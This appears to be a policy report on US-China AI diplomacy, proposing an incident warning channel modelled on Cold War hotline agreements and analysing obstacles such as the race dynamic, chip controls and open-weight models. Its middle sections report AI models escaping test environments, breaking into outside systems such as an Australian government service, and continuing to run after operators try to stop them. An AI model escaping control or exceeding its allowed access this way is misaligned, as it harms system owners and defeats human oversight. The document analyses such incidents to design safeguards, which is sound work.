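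Bessent's account is plausible, since China's disarmament ambassador had told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. But it is one American official's summary of a conversation. Until Beijing publishes something similar, a drafter can treat the 2024 sentence about nuclear weapons as agreed text, but not the wider military commitment.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported a week later that the governments had not announced a separate date. Neither the Chinese account of Shenzhen nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. The governments may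 have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, which is how IANS had interpreted the September text. If so, specialists have yet to work on the details. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish some details.

### Four earlier warning agreements

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people had compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up the original hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which some messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. It was a pair of teleprinters joined by cable, not a telephone, and written messages gave each side time to translate accurately and think before replying. The leaders first used it in a crisis during the Six-Day War in 1967. When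 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship by mistake, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship.

Three later agreements added rules about what governments must tell each other.

| Agreement | What triggers a message | Who sends it, and how fast | What it contains | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
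| Hotline, 1963 | Any emergency, as the leaders judge | Heads of government; staff deliver it promptly | Anything | No duty to reply |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | A possible accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion; unknown objects on missile-warning systems; interference with those systems | Either government, immediately | Not specified | The weapon's owner tries to make it harmless; either side may ask for information |
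| Naval incidents agreement, 1972 | Dangerous encounters between warships or aircraft; planned activities that endanger others | Crews signal at once; governments normally give three to five days' notice of planned dangers | Standard signals at sea; facts about collisions and other incidents | Naval officers review incidents every year |
| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another country's safety | The country responsible for the plant, at once | Time, place, probable cause, expected spread, protective steps | The sender updates its report and answers questions |

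The 1963 US-Soviet agreement created a hotline but did not say when either side had to use it. The 1971 agreement specified when, and made the hotline the main route for urgent messages. So far Washington and Beijing have reached only the equivalent of the 1963 agreement.

The accidents agreement is the closest model for the worst AI incidents, because it covers events that neither government understands yet. Each country must warn the other if its missile-warning system detects an unidentified object that could lead to war, even if the object turns out to be harmless. An AI channel needs the same rule, since officials may take weeks to find out why a model did something. The naval agreement is a better model for routine incidents. Its annual reviews let officers who understood ships discuss collisions and near-collisions without involving their leaders, and the navies kept meeting through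 most of the tense years of the Cold War.

The United States and China have both joined the 1986 convention, so each already accepts a legal duty to report certain nuclear accidents to other countries. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and an AI agreement would probably have a similar exception for military systems. An AI agreement would also be harder to enforce, because countries can detect radiation themselves but may be unable to tell whose model caused a computer intrusion.

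### How to build the channel

For a warning channel to work, the two governments need to agree on what triggers a warning, who sends it, how fast, what it contains, and what the receiver does. According to EconoTimes and Berkowitz, public statements do not specify the triggers, staffing, contents or response. The only public statement on speed is Bessent's remark that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its models, and he gave no deadline. The governments may have settled some of this privately, but companies cannot prepare to report incidents under rules they have not seen.

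The trigger should depend on what a model did, because officials can establish that sooner than why it did it. A reasonable rule would require a warning when an AI system, without its government's authorisation, does any of the following:

- enters or disrupts a computer system in the other country;
- enters a system that either country uses to command its nuclear forces;
- keeps running with access to outside networks after its operator has tried to stop it.

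The words "without its government's authorisation" are necessary because no government will report its own spying, but they create a loophole. A government could stay silent about an accident and, if challenged in private, imply that it was a deliberate operation. No wording can close this loophole completely. The phrase "its models" in Bessent's description also needs clarifying, since anyone can download and run a Chinese open-weight model. The duty to warn should fall on the country where the model is running, because the authorities there have the best chance of stopping it.

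In each country, the office that receives developers' reports would contact its counterpart in the other. Each office would have to be open at all hours, employ staff who understand AI, and have the authority to send a first message without waiting for a minister. Neither country has an obvious agency to run it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) explains that China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while in Washington several agencies share responsibility for it. Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American side of the talks.

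That article describes proposals from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 for American and Chinese security experts. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one of the participants, wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's AI defences might respond automatically to suspicious activity on its network, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone had worked out what happened. The experts warned that leaders could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

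If that is right, the 24-hour deadline suggested earlier for developers' reports is far too slow for the most serious cases. The first message about a nuclear command system should go out as soon as the duty office hears of the problem. For other intrusions into the rival's systems, an hour for the developer to tell its government and another hour for the government to send the warning would be demanding but possible. These deadlines leave no time for an investigation, so the sender must be allowed to say that it does not know the cause. A first message might read:

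> At about 02:00 GMT today, an AI model under test at an American company entered a network that appears to belong to a power company in Guangdong. No American official ordered or approved this. The company cut off the model's access at 04:10. We do not know whether the model left any software behind. We have attached the internet addresses it used. We will send an update by 10:00.

This warning tells the receiver where to look, whether the danger is continuing and when to expect more. It reveals almost nothing about how the company built the model. The statement that no official approved the intrusion matters most for preventing escalation, but it is also the hardest to believe, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The addresses help because Chinese engineers can check them against their own records. A sender that has given accurate technical details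 several times will also be easier to believe in the future.

The receiver should confirm within minutes that it has the message, check the affected system and report what it finds. It can't promise to leave its defences off, but it can commit to asking a question through the channel before retaliating, unless it is still under attack.

### Applying the rules to the 2026 cases

In the break-outs of mid-2026, developers gave models tasks inside what should have been closed environments, but the models reached the internet and continued the tasks on other people's computers. In one case in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

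These cases all began before the September agreement, so there was no channel to use. Under the rules proposed here, the response would depend on how far a model got:

| What the model does | Who should hear about it |
|---|---|
| Tries to leave the test environment and fails | The developer's own safety staff |
| Reaches the internet but enters no outside system | The developer's government |
| Enters a civilian system in a third country | That country's government |
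| Enters a civilian system in the rival country | The rival government, within two hours |
| Enters a nuclear command system | The rival government, at once |

Under this standard, Washington would have called Canberra about the OpenAI case, but not Beijing. It also wouldn't have to call Beijing about any other case in which the model stayed out of Chinese systems and the developer could still stop it. If Washington had to warn Beijing about every escaped test, American companies would have to describe their security failures to a rival. The two governments could discuss the milder cases after the developer had fixed the fault, at a regular technical meeting like the ones their navies hold.

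A warning channel between two countries doesn't cover incidents that start in a third. If one of the people the British AI Security Institute's agents acted against during its hacking tests had been Chinese, a US-China agreement would not have required anyone to tell Beijing.

Late detection is a more serious problem. Suppose the model in the sample message enters the Guangdong network on 1 March, but its developer doesn't notice. On 2 March the power company's engineers find the intruder and trace it to rented servers in the United States. On 30 March the developer discovers from its old records what happened and tells the US government within the hour. The US government warns the Chinese government an hour later. Everyone on the American side has met the deadline, but for four weeks Chinese officials have had to decide by themselves whether the United States attacked a power company.

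A better solution is to let the victim start the conversation. On 2 March, Beijing could send the addresses through the channel and ask whether the activity was American. Washington would then have to ask its developers and cloud companies and send an initial answer within a few hours, even if only to say it was still looking. Starting the deadline when the model entered the network would not fix the problem, because the developer would already be in breach when it found out, and its lawyers might advise it to say nothing.

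Chernobyl is a good precedent for letting the affected country raise the alarm first. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion and before Moscow had announced the accident. The United States and China accepted a similar arrangement for ordinary hacking in 2015, when they agreed to respond to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to set up a hotline for cases in which the response stalled.

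Even with a right to ask questions, the channel depends on how well developers monitor their own models. An agreement should require them to monitor agents during tests and keep the records for at least a year. Each warning should state when the incident began and when the developer noticed it. If developers kept taking several weeks to notice incidents, the governments would know that the channel was of little use in a crisis, however quickly officials passed on the messages.

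### Confidence-building or arms control?

Lonergan argues that people should judge the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals' actions more transparent. Arms control, by contrast, would restrict what the two countries build or do. The September agreement does not slow either country's AI research or change the balance of power between them, and it has no way to enforce or verify compliance. It is meant to reduce the chance that an accident or misunderstanding leads to a conflict neither government wanted.

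The American and Chinese governments both think that AI will decide much of their rivalry. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology. But both governments fear miscalculation. China said in a 2021 position paper that military AI could undermine trust and escalate conflicts. A warning channel lets them act on this fear without first settling the competition. It can also start small. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he expected distrust to hinder them.

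A government can ignore a voluntary measure whenever a warning would be embarrassing, and those may be the cases in which the other side most needs one. The 1971 and 1986 agreements suggest a way around this. Both created binding duties to give notice without limiting weapons or reactors or providing for inspectors. The United States and China could likewise keep most of the channel voluntary and make warnings binding for a few extreme events, beginning with intrusions into nuclear command systems.

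Some of the Brookings-Tsinghua proposals go beyond confidence-building. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have the authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed that AI must never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack the systems that command them, and that energy, finance and healthcare should have further protection. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two militaries could not use the term for different levels of autonomy.

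These red lines would limit military conduct, and neither government has publicly endorsed them. They would still help the channel. If both countries had promised that a person must approve any attack on nuclear command systems, a message that an AI system had entered one by accident would be easier to believe. But the promise would be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot tell from an attack whether an officer approved it, so the channel should not have to wait for the red lines.

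### How failure would show

The most obvious danger is that calls will go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University cites this as a reason to doubt the existing military hotline. She attributes the problem to the Chinese decision-making system, in which nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

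A new line between the same officials would not change that. The agreement could reduce the damage by authorising a junior officer in advance to confirm that a message had arrived and that engineers were checking the system, while the leaders took longer over a political response. Operators of the Cold War hotline exchanged test messages every hour. The two governments could similarly test the AI channel before a crisis by running unannounced drills, and each would learn what share of them the other answered in time.

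False alarms would do slower damage. If American developers together ran 10,000 tests of AI agents a week, and their monitoring software wrongly reported a break-out in one test in a thousand, there would be ten false alarms a week, or about 520 a year. If all of them reached Beijing, officials there would soon stop reading the warnings carefully. A person should therefore check that a model entered an outside system before the government sends a warning, except when that system might be part of nuclear command.

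Too few warnings would also be a bad sign. A year without warnings could mean that there were no serious incidents or that both governments were hiding them. Comparing the channel's records with reports from victims, journalists and security companies would show which. If intrusions that met the agreed trigger kept appearing in the press first, the channel would have failed even if every test call went through.

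The third danger is that a government uses a warning to blame the country that sent it. If Washington admitted that an American model had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing could publish the admission, demand compensation or use it to argue that American companies are reckless. Beijing would run the same risk by warning Washington. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A Chinese official who heard that would have reason to expect American officials to cite a frank warning from Beijing in a speech.

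An agreement can provide that a warning is not an admission of legal fault, and that the receiver will keep it confidential for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while engineers repair the damage. It can't stop a leader from using the information later. If that started to happen, governments would probably keep sending warnings at first, but they would send them later, with fewer technical details and in guarded legal language.

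## The obstacles to a wider US-China agreement

An agreement on testing, off-switches or the size of training runs would limit how fast the United States and China could develop AI, so it faces objections that the warning channel, which sets no such limit, avoided. The two governments could remove some of these objections by bargaining, for example over chips. Others will remain until leaders change their minds about the danger or engineers find better ways to check what a rival is doing.

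### The fear of losing the race

American opponents of limits on AI often argue that China would ignore the limits and pull ahead. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September, Trump answered that the United States was leading and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Officials in Beijing can make the same argument about the United States. A simple game shows when this fear prevents an agreement.

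Suppose each country chooses once between restraint and racing. If both hold back, each scores 3. If one races alone, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. If both race, each scores 2. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these outcomes. A country scores higher by racing whatever its rival does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

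Racing also makes a disaster more likely, and an AI system that escapes control could hurt both countries, whichever built it. Let L be the loss each country expects from a disaster if only one of them races, and M the expected loss if both do. An expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10 per cent chance of losing 15 points counts as 1.5 points. In each cell of the table, the American score comes first.

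| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1 − L, 4 − L |
| **US races** | 4 − L, 1 − L | 2 − M, 2 − M |

Mutual restraint is stable if neither country would gain by breaking it:

3 > 4 − L, which means L > 1

Mutual racing is stable if neither country would gain by stopping alone:

2 − M > 1 − L, which means M − L < 1

Both conditions can hold at once. Suppose L is 1.5 and M is 2. If the two countries are already holding back, each scores 3 and would get only 2.5 by breaking away, so the agreement lasts. But if they are already racing, each scores 0, and a country that stopped alone would drop to −0.5, because it would lose the race and still face the danger its rival was creating. Both governments could therefore fear a disaster, prefer an agreement, and keep racing. Fear alone would make a country stop only if a second racer added a lot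 of danger. With L at 1.5, M would have to exceed 2.5.

With L at 1.5 and M at 2, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections and meters therefore matter a great deal to a limit on training, because they can raise a government's confidence that its rival will hold back, even if its opinion of the danger does not change.

One sceptical government is enough to prevent an agreement. Suppose Beijing accepts these estimates but Washington thinks the expected losses are half as large, 0.75 and 1. Washington then expects 3.25 from racing alone, which is better than 3, and it also does better by racing if China races, so it will race whatever China does. Beijing can see this, so it races too, even though it takes the danger seriously.

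Unlike the players in the game, real governments choose repeatedly, so if one cheats, the other can punish it by speeding up. They can also restrain themselves only a little, and the best reply to the race argument builds on this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold, and estimates that the safety laws being proposed would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training. With a 2 per cent increase, the US could still train a model about 9.8 times bigger than China's best, instead of ten times.

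If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then using 2 per cent more computing to comply with the rules would set a country back about a week. A country that adopted such rules alone would stay almost level with one that was racing. The race argument is therefore weak against testing and off-switches, provided the tests don't delay releases for long, but much stronger against a pause or a cap on training.

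### How big is the American lead?

The American lead looks large in chips but much smaller in finished models. Besides the tenfold estimate, Anthropic describes a "substantial lead in compute" for democracies, though the company is campaigning to keep chips from China and so has a reason to emphasise their importance. ABC News reported in September that Chinese models are often cheaper to use and, by some measures, just as capable.

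If algorithms improve threefold each year, a tenfold advantage in computing is worth about two years. The American lead in released models is probably only months, though, because it is hard to see how anyone could rate Chinese models as equal on any serious measure if they were two years behind. Chinese companies may have made up the difference with good engineering, chips rented abroad, or copying. Comparisons of public models also leave out the stronger ones that American companies have not released, so the true lead could be longer.

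A country with a long lead has room to be careful, but it may also believe that it can win outright. An agreement that freezes current abilities looks like a trap to the country behind, as the Baruch Plan did to Moscow. A short lead is dangerous because both countries may keep racing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the policy newsletter ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would "completely rationally make sense" for both to keep pushing forward, because of AI's economic and military value.

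Amodei therefore wants to widen the lead. In an essay on 12 September, he argued that chip restrictions and related measures could slow China enough to widen it "significantly over the next 3-5 years". The United States could then use some of the extra time for safety. But chip restrictions don't oblige any American company to use the time that way, and a company could instead build stronger models sooner. If Beijing expected that, a wider American lead would give it another reason to race.

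### The American argument over pacing

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Amodei had already pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this was approaching quickly, as AI models that could hardly program four years earlier were now writing most of the big AI developers' software.

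Amodei's September essay went further than the letter. He proposed a three-step plan for slowing the improvement of AI models, as reported in AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026). He also predicted that without a slowdown, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on 30 November.

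Amodei published his detailed plan that day as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sets out its main proposals for American law:

- A much stronger model could not help build the next one until a waiting period had passed, which Amodei suggested might be 60 to 90 days.
- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents.
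- A government agency, or testers it licenses, would test frontier models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- The agency would stop a model that reached a dangerous level of ability without matching safeguards.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, and Amodei said it could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A wait of 60 to 90 days is around ten times the one-week delay from ordinary safety rules, though engineers could keep working without the new model's help. Because the US leads China by only some months, an American government would notice the difference. Washington could reasonably adopt testing rules without China but want China to match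 a waiting period.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, objects to the whole approach. In September he told the companies that they were free to slow down on their own. He thought product liability (lawsuits over harm from a product), rather than government approvals, should discipline them, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He also said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)). VandeHei and Allen reported that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors.

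The companies have given Sacks some support on the first point. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed development before and would do so again. OpenAI has since disclosed that it paused training its most capable models that month. These pauses show that a developer can stop without a government order. But outsiders can't rely on a pause that the company can end whenever it likes, and its competitors have no duty to join. Liability also comes too late for the worst cases. A court can make a company pay for a faulty product, but the damage from a loss of control might exceed everything the company owns.

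The charge of regulatory capture is more serious. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification requirements that Anthropic and OpenAI want. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell closed models, so they would benefit from rules that burdened open-weight developers. Congress could reduce this problem by exempting developers below a compute threshold and keeping the companies out of the agency that sets the tests. It could not eliminate the problem, because the companies know more about frontier models than any official does.

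Amodei's plan is also less suited to a treaty than to American law. In September he considered limiting the computing power used for research, but he now prefers limits based on a model's abilities. An agency with evaluators inside the laboratories could enforce those limits, but a foreign government would not have that access. If Congress passed the plan, negotiators would still need a separate rule that Beijing could verify.

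Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Its prospects improved when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Parekh wrote that Democratic senators are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for 2027, but Trump could veto it, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

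### Trump's rejection of global rules

In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, shortly before his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice, which can prosecute people only after they have broken a law.

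Trump repeated his opposition at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, but reports of his words differ. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation, as he had at the UN. The difference matters to a negotiator because a president who opposes all strong regulation will not sign anything that binds American companies, while one who opposes globalist regulation might accept a deal that leaves enforcement to Washington. The second version fits his earlier speech better and is probably right.

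Trump's actions also suggest that he objects mainly to foreign control. His administration proposed the incident channel, signed the White House Accord with six companies, and tests models before release. China's foreign ministry recorded him calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), although Xinhua's account left this out. A drafter could therefore propose a two-country agreement that creates no new international authority and has each government make its own companies comply. The agreement would still have to avoid appearing to slow American companies down.

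Trump's opinion of the danger is harder to negotiate over. He told the Shenzhen summit that AI is "almost completely good" but has "some bad elements". In the game, this corresponds to a government with a low estimate of L, and rewording a treaty would not give that government a reason to accept a burdensome limit.

### What Chinese officials and scholars object to

Trump also claimed in September that China wants AI left as it is. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July. Trump may have meant only that Beijing doesn't want binding limits on its own companies. That is plausible, since no Chinese text proposes any, but China's public position is that governments should agree on rules.

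Beijing objects to rules that come with efforts to hold China back. In his September essay, for example, Amodei wrote that slowing AI globally would require China's cooperation, but he also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to ...". China's commerce ministry treated one executive's essay as if it were American policy, calling it proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was milder, warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance.

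Chinese scholars made more specific arguments in a Global Times report, which People's Daily republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, found it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic on price and performance, and thought Amodei wanted to protect his company's advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said AI companies gain from making the technology sound dangerous. He argued that once people believe AI will decide national security, its makers become "strategic infrastructure", which raises their valuations and makes it harder for competitors to enter the field.

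Xiang's objection is the hardest to answer. The United States restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed arms agreements with it, but those agreements limited both countries' weapons. Amodei's plan would cut off Chinese companies' chips and slow them much more than American companies, which would keep their lead. Xiao and Liu are right about the commercial interest, but it doesn't show that the danger is false. A company that pauses its own training loses money, and Chinese scientists with no stake in Anthropic have signed similar warnings at the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

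A state newspaper chose these critics, so they are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese experts in general think. None of them argued in the report that frontier AI is safe, and Liu said people should take its long-term risks seriously. They objected to who would bear the burden of safety, which negotiators can do something about.

### Chip export controls

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close a gap in its chip controls. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. The rule requires data centres anywhere in the world to have a US licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Guo accused Washington of stretching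 the idea of national security, and China promised countermeasures.

The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must also apply for licences to import advanced chips, because the United States thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to be diverted to China. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. It will hurt Chinese developers that train models in places such as Malaysia.

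Supporters of the controls argue that Washington can influence chips more easily than any other part of the race. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Others question how long that influence will last, because Chinese companies may learn to make comparable chips. For now, the controls probably do slow China down, given that Xi made loosening them one of his main requests on his September visit.

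US restrictions on China's access to frontier computing also make an agreement harder to reach. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ABC News, said the obvious question in Beijing is what cooperation on frontier safety would even look like while those restrictions are in place. That is easy to answer for a warning channel or a ban on helping terrorists make biological weapons, since neither requires equal numbers of chips. But there is no good answer yet for a training limit, because China would be promising not to use computing power that the United States was already trying to deny it, and might reasonably expect something in return.

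The November rule lets Washington offer Chinese companies licences to rent computing abroad. These are a better concession than chip sales because the US government can suspend a licence if China breaks the agreement, but nobody can take back chips once they are sold. The licences could allow Chinese companies to train models in certain overseas data centres, on condition that inspectors can meter the work and test the models before release. China would get more computing, and the United States would learn more about Chinese models than it can from outside.

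Chinese companies would hesitate to train their best models where foreigners could watch the training, and the offer will lose value as China's own chips improve. American critics would also object that the offer narrows the US lead. But the officials who would have to make the trade are well placed to do it, because the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI talks with China.

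The administration is divided, however. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that in November Bessent challenged the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in the White House Situation Room, amid a wider disagreement over selling American chips abroad. Chinese negotiators can't be sure that one department won't block another's offer.

### Open-weight models

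Chinese companies publish many of their best models, and Xi has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. American companies mostly sell access to closed models. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so a rule that required safeguards to keep working after release would burden Chinese developers more than American ones.

Supporters of open models argue that these models make people safer. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during the summer, the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models. Those models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model. This is good evidence that defenders need models that will help them, but not that everyone should have the most dangerous ones. Developers could give trusted defenders early access to closed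 models, as the scientists in London proposed.

Developing countries have their own reason to resist limits on open models. Pakistan's representative warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If Beijing agreed to restrict the publication of these models, it would give up a commercial strategy and some of its appeal to these countries.

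A narrow rule that let developers publish any model below a set level of dangerous ability might still be acceptable. American companies would probably reach that level first, because they are ahead. Chinese companies could keep publishing for some months, and after that would have to delay only their most dangerous models. The delay would become a greater burden as more Chinese models reached the limit. Negotiators could bargain over the delay, but it would be needed until researchers found safeguards that survive publication.

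### Copying and cyberattacks

In early September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT by training on their outputs. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. It accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

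Both governments are partly right about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It is common and often legitimate, for example when a company makes a smaller version of its own model. It is much less defensible when a developer gets the outputs through false accounts or breaks the terms under which it bought access. Copying matters for safety because the copy may have much of the original's ability without its safeguards. It also weakens the case for American restraint, because a rival could sell a less careful imitation of a model that a company spent months making safe.

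The two governments could agree on what counts as illegitimate copying, and each could promise to investigate complaints against its own companies. The United States and China made a similar arrangement for ordinary hacking in 2015. The hacking dispute is harder to settle, since each government spies on the other and will not promise to stop. But a government can accuse its rival of theft and still want a warning when the rival's AI system has escaped. The accusations did not prevent the two governments from agreeing on a channel in September, about two weeks later.

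### Party security and military secrets

For China's leaders, AI safety includes the security of the Communist Party's rule. The head of the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and political security, recently called for China to move faster in setting up a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks". An official with those responsibilities may be thinking as much about foreign spies and online dissent as about losing control of AI. Beijing would be especially suspicious of foreign auditors who could interview employees and read records in a Chinese data centre.

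Bargaining won't persuade the Chinese Communist Party to care less about its survival. Drafters can work around this by leaving political content out of the agreement and using checks that reveal only a result, such as whether a model passed a hacking test. The party also has a selfish reason to cooperate, because a system that no one can control threatens any government, perhaps especially one that insists on controlling everything important.

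Neither country will let inspectors see what its armed forces are building, but an agreement that covers only civilian developers may not reassure anyone. In the example above, a country should hold back only if it is more than 50 per cent confident that its rival is doing the same. If American officials thought there was a 60 per cent chance that China was racing in secret military laboratories, their confidence could be at most 40 per cent, and the United States should race too, however well Chinese companies were behaving. A neutral site that tests models without exposing them could eventually help, but none exists. Until one does, an agreement has to consist of duties that are worth keeping even if the other country's military ignores them.

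### Can either government bind its companies?

A promise from Washington is useful to Beijing only if American companies obey it, and the US has not always enforced its chip controls. In early 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on chip exports and would replace it, but it did not replace the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Korea Times. If the US government can leave a national security rule unenforced for that long, Chinese officials have reason to doubt that it would enforce a safety rule its companies disliked.

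In June, the administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models effectively off the market. So it can act quickly against a company, but it has no dedicated law for stopping a dangerous training run. The White House Accord is voluntary, and American companies disagree with one another. Roytburg named Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among those who don't support the call for shared rules. A law like the one Amodei wants would make an American promise more believable, even if Congress passed it for purely domestic reasons.

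The Chinese government has more power over companies than the US government does, but has used it mostly to control content, not frontier risks. It could probably order a developer to stop training a model, but American officials would doubt that it wanted to, particularly if the developer was helping China catch up. Beijing could partly reduce that doubt by making its companies' voluntary safety pledges binding before negotiations begin.

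### What bargaining could change

Some of these obstacles are disagreements about facts and others are gaps in technology, so negotiators will waste time if they treat them all as conflicts of interest.

| Obstacle | What would reduce it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing the race | Reliable evidence that the rival is holding back | Technology |
| Low estimates of the danger | Test results or incidents that sceptical leaders believe | Belief |
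| Trump's objection to global rules | A two-country text that each government enforces at home | Bargaining |
| Chip controls | Licences for monitored computing abroad | Bargaining |
| Open-weight models | Short delays for dangerous models; later, lasting safeguards | Bargaining, then technology |
| Copying | A shared definition and a duty to investigate | Bargaining |
| Party security and military secrecy | Tests that reveal only the result | Mainly technology |
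| Weak control over companies | Binding laws in each country | Domestic politics |

A single exchange could address the obstacles in the bargaining rows. Washington might offer revocable licences for monitored computing and promise that the safety agreement would not create new grounds for blocking ordinary Chinese products. Beijing might investigate complaints about copying and require its developers to test models before publishing them and to delay the dangerous ones. Both governments would accept the same duties to test their models and be able to halt them. The exchange would not include a training limit, because neither government could yet be confident that the other was complying.

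The two governments are under some time pressure. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, about four weeks after their leaders are due to meet in Miami. Talks on extending the truce would be a natural place to discuss chip licences. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both governments may want to begin with something easy to build trust. Farm deals may improve relations, but they would not show American officials what Chinese AI companies are training.

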